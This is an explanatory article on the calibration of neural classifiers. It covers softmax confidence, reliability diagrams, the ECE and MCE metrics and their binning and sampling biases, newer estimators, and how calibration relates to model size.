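# Model size and the calibration of neural classifiers

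## What it means for a classifier to be calibrated

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat", "dog" or "toad". Most neural classifiers also attach a probability to each class. A classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% are right. This matters to anyone who acts on the probabilities as well as the labels. A hospital that sends only uncertain scans to a physician, for example, relies on the probabilities to identify them.

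A larger network is usually more accurate than a smaller one of the same design, but its probabilities are not reliably more trustworthy. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained convolutional networks (image networks that slide small learned filters across a picture) in eight sizes on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes. The smallest network, with about 22,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), classified 42% of the test pictures correctly and gave its chosen class an average probability of 0.425. A network with 1.2 million parameters classified 72% correctly but gave its chosen class an average probability of 0.83, so a user who took its probabilities at face value would have overestimated its accuracy by about eleven percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between probability and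 accuracy, was 0.013 for the smallest network and 0.110 for this one. The error did not keep growing with size, since the largest network, with 4.7 million parameters, was 75% accurate and had an ECE of 0.082.

### From logits to probabilities

A network passes its input through successive layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

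pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. Suppose there are three classes, with logits 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0, and division gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The classifier predicts the first class. Its confidence, meaning the probability of the class it predicts, is about 0.87.

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 104, 102 and 100 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 0. Doubling the gaps, to logits of 8, 4 and 0, raises the top probability to 0.98 but leaves the order of the classes, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. Because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, a network can become more confident by widening the gap between that logit and the others, without becoming more accurate.

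### Calibrated in what sense?

Nothing in the softmax formula makes a confidence of 0.87 correct 87% of the time. That is a further condition, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote it down for the predicted class as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, then, 80 should be correct. The condition is about groups of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, and neither result can show that 0.7 was the proper figure for it. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the smallest useful example: if ten predictions at 0.7 include seven correct ones, the classifier is calibrated at that level, and if they include only four it is not. (Ten is a small sample, of course, and real tests use thousands.)

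Top-label calibration, also known as confidence calibration, concerns only the probability of the predicted class. A stronger condition covers the whole probability vector. Among all inputs that receive the vector (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), for example, 10% should belong to the first class, 20% to the second and 70% to the third. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with an example involving a car. Two classifiers receive the same image and both assign 0.9 to "no creature", but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other assigns it to "animal". A top-label test treats the two outputs as identical, though the car might have good reason to react differently to them.

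A classifier can pass the weaker test and fail the stronger one. One constructed example outputs six probability vectors equally often, each with a confidence of 60%.

| Predicted probabilities | Actual class frequencies | Accuracy of the top class |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 60% | 60% |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 0%, 70%, 30% | 70% |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 60% | 60% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 50% |
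| 60%, 10%, 30% | 70%, 0%, 30% | 70% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% | 50% |

The last column averages 60%, so top-label calibration is perfect, but no row's actual class frequencies match its predicted probabilities. The classifier also passes an intermediate test, class-wise calibration, which checks the probabilities of each class separately. For instance, in the two rows that give the first class a probability of 10%, its actual frequencies are 20% and 0%, which average 10%.

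Researchers mostly settle for the top-label version, which Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calls the most common form. They do so largely because calibration of the full probability vector is hard to test. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that telling a perfectly calibrated vector from a badly calibrated one takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of classes. A direct test is therefore infeasible with 1,000 classes, as in the standard ImageNet benchmark. "Calibration" without a qualifier usually means the top-label condition, and a good result on it does not show whether the probabilities given to the other classes are reliable.

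### Overconfidence, underconfidence and the reliability diagram

A classifier is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence falls short. The same classifier can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, which is usually checked with a reliability diagram. The diagram groups test predictions by confidence (0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on) and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

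Weather forecasters used this method long before machine learning existed. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so that group's point is somewhat above the diagonal. Fifteen forecasts are weak evidence, but the diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, as Guo and colleagues note.

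Research on neural networks has focused mostly on overconfidence, but a more accurate network can also be underconfident, meaning that it is right more often than its probabilities imply. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared image models of different generations on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. The reliability diagrams showed that the newer models were underconfident. A rising ECE is therefore evidence that calibration is getting worse, but not that models are becoming more overconfident.

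### Accuracy and calibration come apart

Pavlovic describes a test set of ten pictures: seven cats, two dogs and a toad. A classifier that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on this set, but it is useless because its answer doesn't depend on the picture. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that forecasts that always repeat the base rate are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, the concentration of probability on few outcomes. They say a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

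Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time, but its confidence is always 99.9%. Over 1,000 predictions, that confidence implies one error, but the classifier makes 50. Its probabilities are far more misleading than those of the classifier that always answers "cat", even though it is far more useful. Replacing 99.9% with 95% throughout would calibrate it without changing any predictions.

Alnemari and colleagues' smallest network falls between these cases. Its average confidence was 0.57 when it was right and 0.32 when it was wrong, so its probabilities carried some information. Alnemari and colleagues warn that its low ECE mostly reflects a match between overall confidence and overall accuracy, and need not mean good calibration at each confidence level. The second part of that warning seems too strong, because they computed the ECE over 15 groups of predictions, and an average gap of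 0.013 leaves little room for a large gap in any group that holds many predictions. But the network's accuracy was only 42%, so its low ECE does not make it a good classifier.

### What the training loss promises

There is a reason to expect calibration from training. A network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its output was. The usual loss is negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. For the probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 the NLL is 0.14 if the first class is the true one, 2.14 if the second is and 4.14 if the third is. An alternative is the Brier score, named after the author of *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It takes the squared difference between each class's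 probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, and adds the squares up. The same three probabilities score 0.03 if the first class is true and 1.53 if the second is. (Many authors halve the figure.)

Both losses are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the lowest average loss. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. A forecast of 0.8 has an average NLL of 0.50. A forecast of 0.6 has 0.59, and an overconfident 0.99 has 0.93 because its loss is so large when the event doesn't happen. Accuracy is 80% for every forecast above one half, since they all lead to the same prediction. A network that reached the lowest possible NLL over all inputs would output the true probabilities and so be calibrated.

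The guarantee has two conditions, and real networks can violate either. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that it holds in the limit of infinite data, and that overfitting or a mismatch between model and problem can break it. The amount of data matters because training reduces the loss on the training examples, while calibration concerns new ones. If 80 of 100 very similar pictures show cats, the best probability of "cat" for a new picture of that kind is 0.8. But a network flexible enough to tell the 100 pictures apart can bring its training loss close to zero by memorizing each picture's label and giving it a probability near 1.

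Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a poorly suited model can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. In their example, two classes are equally common. Inputs of the first class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and those of the second between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. Its best curve slopes through the middle region, where the true probability is flat, so its probabilities are badly off. Logistic regression could also output a constant 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the sloping curve has the lower NLL.

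A classifier can also have a low loss and be poorly calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that any proper loss splits into calibration loss and refinement loss, which comes from giving the same probabilities to inputs of different classes. With two equally common classes, a constant prediction of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.5, all of it refinement loss. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on each class, at a constant confidence of 99.9%, scores about 0.100, of which 0.095 is refinement loss and 0.005 is calibration loss. Its total loss is about a fifth of the constant prediction's, even though its calibration is worse. A larger network can likewise have a lower total loss than a smaller one but worse calibration.

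Temperature scaling is a correction made after training. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, and the confidence is then the largest value of softmax(z / T). A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. In the example with logits 4, 2 and 0, T = 2 lowers confidence from 0.87 to 0.67. Accuracy does not change because the order of the classes stays the same.

### What "size" means

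A network's size can mean its depth (the number of layers), its width (the number of filters or units in each layer), or its total number of parameters. Depth and width affect the parameter count differently. Doubling the depth of a convolutional network roughly doubles its parameters, whereas doubling the width roughly quadruples them, because each filter operates on the output of every filter in the previous layer. In experiments by Alnemari and colleagues, increasing the width 16-fold raised the parameter count from 22,000 to 4.7 million, about 216-fold. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore differ considerably in depth and width, and a finding about depth may not hold for width.

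Outside controlled experiments, size rarely changes alone. Developers tend to train larger networks longer and on more data, often with a newer recipe. Many networks are also pretrained on a large general dataset before they learn the task of interest. The networks Minderer and colleagues examined included some pretrained on 1.3 million images and others on as many as 300 million, and longer pretraining by itself made networks more accurate but worse calibrated. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that calibration tended to worsen with size among networks trained from scratch. A pretrained Vision Transformer was better calibrated, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of size, but an ablation that trained the same architecture from scratch traced the improvement to pretraining.

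Comparisons within a model family, whose networks share an architecture and training recipe but differ in size, come closest to isolating the effect of size. Even then, the same recipe does not affect every network equally. Alnemari and colleagues trained all their networks for 200 passes over the same 50,000 images. By the end, the largest plain convolutional network had fitted the training images almost completely, with a training loss of 0.028, but still misclassified about a quarter of the test set.

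## Measuring miscalibration: ECE, MCE and their limits

Checking calibration exactly would require knowing how often predictions at each confidence value are right. A network's confidence can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so a test set rarely contains two predictions with exactly the same confidence, let alone enough to estimate an accuracy. Researchers therefore group predictions into bins, as in a reliability diagram, and summarize the gaps between confidence and accuracy in one number. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the two usual summaries, the ECE and the maximum calibration error (MCE), in 2015. Most later work uses the form that Guo and colleagues gave them in 2017.

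### The binned formulas

Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width, and let Bₘ be the set of test predictions whose confidence falls in bin m. Let acc(Bₘ) be the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. With n test predictions in total,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

MCE = maxₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin counting in proportion to its size, and the MCE is the largest gap in any bin. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, which is still a common choice.

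Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into three bins:

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 700 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.049 |

The ECE is 0.064 and the MCE is 0.07. Average confidence over all 1,000 predictions is 0.884 and accuracy is 0.82, a difference of 0.064. This difference equals the ECE because all three bins are overconfident. If some bins were underconfident, the ECE would be larger than the difference. Comparing the two therefore shows whether a reported ECE mixes overconfidence with underconfidence. For Alnemari and colleagues' network with 1.2 million parameters, for example, the overall difference of about 0.11 matches the ECE, so almost all of its calibration error was overconfidence.

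### Why MCE is unstable

Adding ten predictions at a confidence of 0.35, all of them wrong, creates a new bin with a gap of 0.35. This raises the MCE from 0.07 to 0.35, but the ECE only from 0.064 to 0.067, because the new bin holds about 1% of the predictions. Ten predictions are too few to estimate accuracy reliably, and even a perfectly calibrated bin of ten at this confidence would have a gap of about 0.12 on average.

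Guo and colleagues suggested the MCE for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters most, but warned that it seems very sensitive to the binning scheme and poorly suited to small test sets. Their own results support this warning. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 of their 19 combinations of network and dataset, and the MCE in 16. On a set of movie reviews with five sentiment classes (SST fine-grained), the ECE fell from 6.7% to 2.6% while the MCE rose from 27.9% to 44.8%. On Reuters news articles, the ECE hardly changed, from 0.85% to 0.91%, but the MCE rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. Another correction method, Bayesian binning into quantiles, roughly halved the ECE of a small image network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, but raised its MCE from 8% to 82%.

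Sparse bins are the likely cause. The Reuters test set has 2,189 documents, and the network classified 97% of them correctly, mostly with high confidence, so the lower bins can't have held many. Temperature scaling changes every confidence that is below 1, which puts different predictions into those bins, and a few errors in the same bin are enough to determine the MCE. An MCE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many predictions were in the bin that produced it.

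### What a low ECE does not rule out

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors cancel inside a bin. Suppose the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 holds 50 predictions at 0.62 that are right 68% of the time and 50 at 0.68 that are right 62% of the time. Every prediction is off by 0.06, but average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins limit this cancellation. Lane notes that with a single bin for the whole range, ECE only compares overall confidence with overall accuracy.

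Errors can also cancel between groups of inputs, whatever the choice of bins. For example, a classifier might make 1,000 diagnoses at a confidence of 0.8 and be right for 738 of 900 ordinary patients (82%) and 62 of 100 patients with a particular medical history (62%). It is then right 800 times in total and its ECE is zero, even though 0.8 is much too high for the smaller group. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, discuss this kind of case and multicalibration, a stronger requirement that a classifier be calibrated within each of many subgroups. Lane describes the grouping diagram, a way to look for this problem. It splits each bin of a reliability diagram into two groups of inputs whose accuracies differ as much as possible, but it requires the input features as well as the confidences.

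The ECE also shares the limits of top-label calibration. It ignores the probabilities given to classes other than the predicted one, and it can be low even when a network's probabilities are uninformative.

Still, a low ECE limits how much a person can lose by acting on the probabilities as if they were calibrated, compared with the best possible use of the same probabilities. Gopalan and Hu consider decisions that depend on a yes-or-no outcome and have payoffs between 0 and 1. Across these decisions, the largest loss is between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. An ECE of 0.064 would thus mean a worst-case loss of between 0.004 and 0.128. The result applies to the true ECE, defined without bins, which is difficult to estimate.

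### Tiny changes and large jumps

A tiny shift in a classifier's probabilities can change its ECE by almost 0.5. In Gopalan and Hu's example, two inputs are equally common, and one always belongs to class 0 and the other to class 1. A classifier that gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 for both inputs is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second, its ECE is 0.499, because class 1 never occurs with the first input and always occurs with the second. Binning does not fix this. An even number of bins has an edge at 0.5, so the ECE is still 0.499, whereas an odd number puts both predictions in the middle bin and gives an ECE of zero.

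The same can happen with top-label confidence. Suppose 1,000 predictions all have a confidence of 0.8 and 800 are correct. If the confidence of the correct predictions rises to 0.8001 and that of the other 200 falls to 0.7999, the ECE with 15 equal-width bins goes from zero to 0.32, because 0.8 is a bin edge. A jump this large requires many predictions with nearly the same confidence, and a network's confidences are usually more spread out. Moving a single prediction across an edge changes the ECE by at most 2/n, which is 0.0002 for a test set of 10,000.

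More seriously, no method can estimate the ECE accurately for every possible classifier and dataset. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) adapt a proof of this in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, using a version of the ECE that averages squared gaps. If the classifier's predictions cover some interval around a value c, then for any estimator there is a data distribution on which the estimator's average result is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, or 0.125 at c = 0.5, however large the test set. This is because true accuracy could swing up and down between the confidence values in the sample. Every practical estimator therefore assumes that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence, which is reasonable for neural networks but not guaranteed.

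### The choice of bins

Equal-width bins work poorly for accurate networks, whose confidences are mostly close to 1. The top bin holds most of the predictions and the lower bins hold very few, as in the example where one bin holds 700 of 1,000 predictions. The alternative is equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. They are narrow where predictions are dense and wide where predictions are sparse.

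Changing the scheme or the number of bins can noticeably change the results for the same predictions. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* warns that this fairly arbitrary choice lets an analyst "fudge results", deliberately or not, and that this is especially awkward for regulators who want a universal standard.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues tested whether the binned ECE is reliable for choosing how to correct a network's probabilities. For each of ten image networks, they used the ECE with 15 equal-width bins to choose among three correction methods. They compared each choice with the one implied by a more careful estimate of the true error, made by fitting smooth curves to the data. The choices agreed for only three networks. With the improved estimator they proposed, described below, the choices agreed for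 seven.

### Sampling noise and accuracy

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. Suppose a bin holds n predictions, all at a confidence of p, and a share p of such predictions is right in the long run. In the sample, the share will differ from p by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so positive and negative deviations add up instead of cancelling. If the deviations are roughly normal, the expected gap is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, or about

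0.8 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

| Predictions in the bin | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The size of this error depends on accuracy. With 50 predictions per bin, a calibrated model has an expected ECE of 0.052 if its confidence is around 70%, and 0.025 if its confidence is around 95%. The less accurate model looks about twice as badly calibrated, though neither is miscalibrated. Smaller networks are usually less accurate, so noise inflates their ECE more, which can hide a real decline in calibration as networks grow.

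Noise inflates the measured gap much less when the true gap is large. If a bin of 50 predictions with confidence 0.7 has a true gap of 0.10, the average measured gap is about 0.103, because chance deviations rarely change the gap's sign and so mostly cancel. If the true gap is zero, the average measured gap is 0.052. A model with a true gap of 0.10 in every such bin would therefore appear only about 0.05 worse than a perfectly calibrated one.

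Roelofs and colleagues confirmed this pattern on realistic data. They fitted a distribution of confidences and a curve relating accuracy to confidence, both based on a real network's outputs, and calculated the true calibration error from them. They then drew artificial test sets, computed the ECE on each and compared the average with the true error. In one simulation, they took the confidences of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, set the true error to zero, and drew a million test sets of 200 predictions. The binned ECE was systematically well above zero. The bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models, and the best number of bins grew with the size of the test set.

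CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test pictures, or about 667 per bin with 15 bins. By the same arithmetic, a perfectly calibrated network with accuracy near that of Alnemari and colleagues' smallest network would have an ECE of roughly 0.01 from sampling alone. The 0.013 they measured is therefore close to the lowest value anyone could expect, and differences among networks at that level mean little. The 0.110 they measured for the network with 1.2 million parameters is far too large to be sampling noise.

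### How the number of bins can reverse a trend

Minderer and colleagues showed that this bias can change a study's conclusion. They compared BiT models (large convolutional networks) that differed in size and in the amount and duration of pretraining. After temperature scaling, ECE was almost linear in classification error, but the number of bins determined whether it rose or fell as error increased. The same predictions could therefore support the claim that more accurate networks are better calibrated or worse calibrated.

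Wide bins let errors cancel, which lowers the ECE, while narrow bins add noise, which raises it. This noise is greater for less accurate models, so using many narrow bins favors the more accurate models in a comparison.

Minderer and colleagues worked out the noise term for the squared gap, which is easier to handle than the absolute gap. For a single prediction, let A be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let C be its confidence. The measured gap in bin i is the difference between the averages of C and A over the bin's nᵢ predictions. The expected square of any noisy quantity is its true value squared plus its variance, so the measured squared gap is too large by

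(1/nᵢ) · (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[A, C]),

with all three terms computed within the bin. Var[A] equals α(1 − α), where α is the bin's accuracy. It is 0.21 at 70% and 0.0475 at 95%. The covariance is larger when confidence distinguishes right from wrong predictions within the bin, and accurate models tend to do better on this too, which lowers their bias further. In narrow bins, though, confidence barely varies, so Var[A] dominates.

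The bias of the whole measure is the sum of the bins' terms, each weighted by the bin's share of the predictions, nᵢ/n. The nᵢ cancels, leaving the sum of the bins' variances divided by n. Doubling the number of bins therefore roughly doubles the bias, whether the bins have equal width or equal mass.

Large test sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. Minderer and colleagues' main analysis used 100 equal-mass bins on 40,000 ImageNet images, or 400 per bin. A perfectly calibrated bin of that size has an expected gap of about 0.018 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.009 at 0.95. Several of their reported ECEs lie between 0.01 and 0.03, so sampling noise could account for much of the smallest ones. They advise looking at accuracy and ECE together. The ranking by ECE alone changed with the binning, but the set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed.

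### Estimators with less bias

The simplest improvement is to use equal-mass bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that these bins gave a more accurate estimate than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried. They require nothing extra, but the analyst still has to choose how many to use.

A debiased estimator recomputes each bin's result with predictions left out to estimate how much noise contributes to it, then subtracts that amount. In the simulations, it worked best for models that were already well calibrated. When the estimate is subtracted from a number close to zero, the resulting error can be negative, which is awkward to report but expected.

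Roelofs and colleagues' own proposal, the monotone sweep, chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds bins one at a time for as long as accuracy does not fall from any bin to the next. When a fall appears, it goes back to the last number of bins without one and computes the ECE there. The method assumes that a reasonable classifier should not become less accurate as its confidence increases, so it treats a fall as a sign that the bins have become too small. This method did best for poorly calibrated models. But if accuracy really does fall over some range of confidence, the sweep will stop early and may miss the problem.

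Cumulative measures avoid bins. They sort the predictions by confidence and keep a running total of correct answers minus confidence, divided by n. The error is the largest distance of this total from zero. In the example with 1,000 predictions, the total ends at −0.064, so the measure matches the ECE. In the bin where opposite errors cancelled, the total rises to 0.03 before returning to zero, so the measure detects the errors that the ECE missed. But 0.03 is still smaller than the true average gap of 0.06, because overconfidence at one level partly offsets underconfidence at another.

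### Measures that change smoothly

The jumps in the ECE come from its definition, so a better estimator can't remove them. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from a classifier's distance from calibration, which is the average amount by which its predictions would have to change to match the nearest perfectly calibrated classifier. For the classifier that outputs 0.499 and 0.501, the distance is at most 0.001, since changing both to 0.5 calibrates it. The paper then identifies measures that bound this distance, and are bounded by it, up to a fixed power. The ECE doesn't meet this condition, but smooth calibration error, interval calibration error and Laplace kernel calibration error do, and all three can be estimated efficiently.

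Smooth calibration error is the easiest to compare with the ECE. Both multiply each difference y − c between the outcome y (1 or 0) and the prediction c by a weight w(c) between −1 and 1, then take the largest average that any allowed choice of weights can produce. The ECE allows any weights in that range, so they can switch from −1 to 1 between predictions of 0.499 and 0.501. Smooth calibration error only allows weights that change by no more than the prediction does. Between 0.499 and 0.501 they can differ by at most 0.002, so the error of that classifier drops from 0.499 to about 0.0005.

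Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, explain that the smooth calibration error on a test set can be computed by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, with one weight per prediction. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The smooth calibration error is also linked to the training loss, because the most that a smooth adjustment of the predictions can reduce the squared loss lies between the square of the smooth calibration error and twice that error. When the smooth calibration error is small, such an adjustment can therefore improve the loss only slightly.

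Gopalan and Hu list one property that the smooth calibration error lacks, an extension to many classes, so for a 1,000-class network it applies most directly to whether the top prediction is right. Its values can also be hard to interpret. If predictions at 0.62 are right 68% of the time and predictions at 0.68 are right 62% of the time, the smooth calibration error is 0.002, even though every prediction is off by 0.06. When all errors are in the same direction, as in the first worked example, it equals the ECE, so the choice between the two matters less for a network that is overconfident at every level than for one with small or mixed errors.

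### Estimators from 2026

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ordinary ECE without bins. It splits the test set into five parts and trains a small model on four of them to predict the true frequency from the classifier's output. On the fifth, it uses this model only to decide whether each prediction is too high or too low, and measures how far the outcomes deviate in that direction on average. If every direction is right, this average is the true ECE. Wrong directions can only lower it, so on average the estimate never exceeds the true value. A similar calculation separates overconfidence from underconfidence.

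Berta and colleagues tested estimators of calibration error, including V-ECE, on classifiers trained on tabular data. They replaced the real labels with artificial ones drawn from a known calibration curve, so that the true error was known. They ran 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers and five on 168 multiclass classifiers. For the two-class ECE, most methods that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the trials, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. V-ECE was the most accurate method for multiclass problems, but for two classes its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins.

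Methods that fitted and measured on the same data were better than V-ECE at ranking two-class classifiers by ECE. When comparing model sizes, the ranking matters as much as the values. An estimate that tends to be too low can mislead if it underestimates ECE more for one model than for another. Berta and colleagues also caution that many of their two-class classifiers were well calibrated to begin with, and the results may not apply to image networks.

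Chatterjee and Barber's method, rankECE, is simpler. It sorts the predictions, subtracts each one from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products. Neighbors have nearly the same predicted probability but independent outcomes, so chance deviations average out to zero, while a shared error remains. If predictions at 0.97 are right 90% of the time, the average product is (−0.07)², or 0.0049. The method has no parameters to tune, and its expected value never exceeds the true squared error. For a fixed amount of variation in the calibration curve, the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

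However, the general bound on its sampling error is loose. With 10,000 predictions, the bound allows a deviation of about 0.03 at 95% certainty, several times the 0.0049 in the example. The actual noise is usually much smaller. For a calibrated classifier at a confidence of 0.9, the standard deviation is about 0.001.

### Reporting a loss as well

NLL and the Brier score need no bins and have no such upward bias, but they combine calibration with accuracy. Splitting them into calibration and refinement brings back the grouping problem. As Lane explains, the classical split is useful only when many predictions have the same probability, and if all of them differ, the calibration term equals the whole score. NLL also depends heavily on rare cases. A single prediction that gives the labelled class a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, and one wrong label in the test set can cause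 this. The Brier score is bounded, so it is less sensitive to such cases.

Minderer and colleagues separated calibration from accuracy by fitting a straight line between classification error and NLL (or Brier score) across all their models. A model's position relative to the line shows whether its loss is better or worse than its accuracy would suggest. That position depends on which other models are included, so the method suits large surveys better than comparisons of two networks.

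To compare two networks, it is more useful to compute the loss before and after temperature scaling. The calibration part of a proper loss is the amount that the best possible adjustment of the predictions would remove, and temperature scaling, fitted on separate data, gives a lower estimate of that amount. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues reported an NLL of 1.498 for a 110-layer residual network and 1.664 for LeNet, a much smaller and older design, so the larger network was better by NLL alone. Temperature scaling lowered the residual network's NLL to 1.044 but LeNet's only to 1.656. Miscalibration therefore accounted for at least 0.45 of the larger network's loss and about 0.01 of the smaller one's, a difference that can't be seen from the original losses alone.

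### Comparing two model sizes

A sound comparison of two networks starts with each one's accuracy and average confidence on the same test set, and the signed difference between accuracy and confidence. This difference needs no bins, shows whether a network is overconfident or underconfident on average, and has little sampling noise. With 10,000 test cases and 72% accuracy, the standard error is below 0.005. Because overconfidence on some cases can cancel underconfidence on others, the comparison should also include the ECE, with the binning scheme and number of bins stated. Equal-mass bins are the better default. Repeating the calculation with, say, 10, 15, 50 and 100 bins shows whether the networks' ranking depends on the number of bins, and a debiased estimate shows how much of the difference in ECE is noise.

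Each ECE also needs a baseline, because noise affects the two networks' ECEs by different amounts. A simulation can provide this baseline by keeping a network's confidences, marking each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, and computing the ECE. The average over a thousand runs is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences would be expected to have. An ECE of 0.02 is weak evidence of miscalibration if the baseline is 0.018 and strong evidence if it is 0.004.

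The report should give all of these figures both before and after temperature scaling, with T fitted separately for each network on data outside the test set. The original values matter to anyone who uses the probabilities as they are. The scaled values show whether the networks still differ after each network's average over- or underconfidence is corrected, and T shows how large a correction each one needed. The report should also include NLL or the Brier score, so that a network does not appear better merely because its predictions are vague.

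A measured difference in calibration between two networks can depend on both the test set and the training runs. Bootstrapping, which recomputes the difference on many random resamples of the test cases, shows how much it depends on the test set. It does not remove the bias of the binned ECE or measure variation between training runs. Two networks of the same size can differ because of their random starting values, so a claim about size should rest on several training runs at each size.

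## The 2017 experiments on residual networks

Guo and colleagues reported at the International Conference on Machine Learning in August 2017 that modern networks were poorly calibrated. They called this a great surprise because earlier research had found the opposite. Their results influenced the later debate. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues revisited the question, starting from the apparent trend that newer, more accurate models are less well calibrated.

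### Well-calibrated networks in 2005

The earlier finding came from *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), which compared ten learning methods, including neural networks, on eight two-class problems. One problem was to tell the letters A to M from N to Z, and two others used medical data. Each model learned from 4,000 examples, a small number by later standards. The reliability diagrams had ten bins and plotted the predicted probability of one fixed class against how often that class occurred.

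For neural networks, the points followed the diagonal closely. Boosted trees and support vector machines, both popular at the time, gave probabilities too far from 0 and 1, while naive Bayes, which treats the input features as independent, gave probabilities too close to them. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also tried to correct each method's probabilities, for example with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to held-out data. The correction greatly improved the probabilities from boosted trees but made those from neural networks worse on average. They noted that a two-class network already ends in an S-shaped function, so it resembles a method whose outputs have already been corrected.

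These results show little about the effect of size, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained networks "of many sizes" but did not list or compare the sizes. For the diagrams, they also picked the best-calibrated model of each kind on each problem, before or after correction, from many candidates. In an abstract for a meteorology conference in January 2005, also titled *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) mention 2,000 models per problem across seven methods. The diagrams therefore show how well calibrated a carefully chosen network can be, which may be much better than a typical one.

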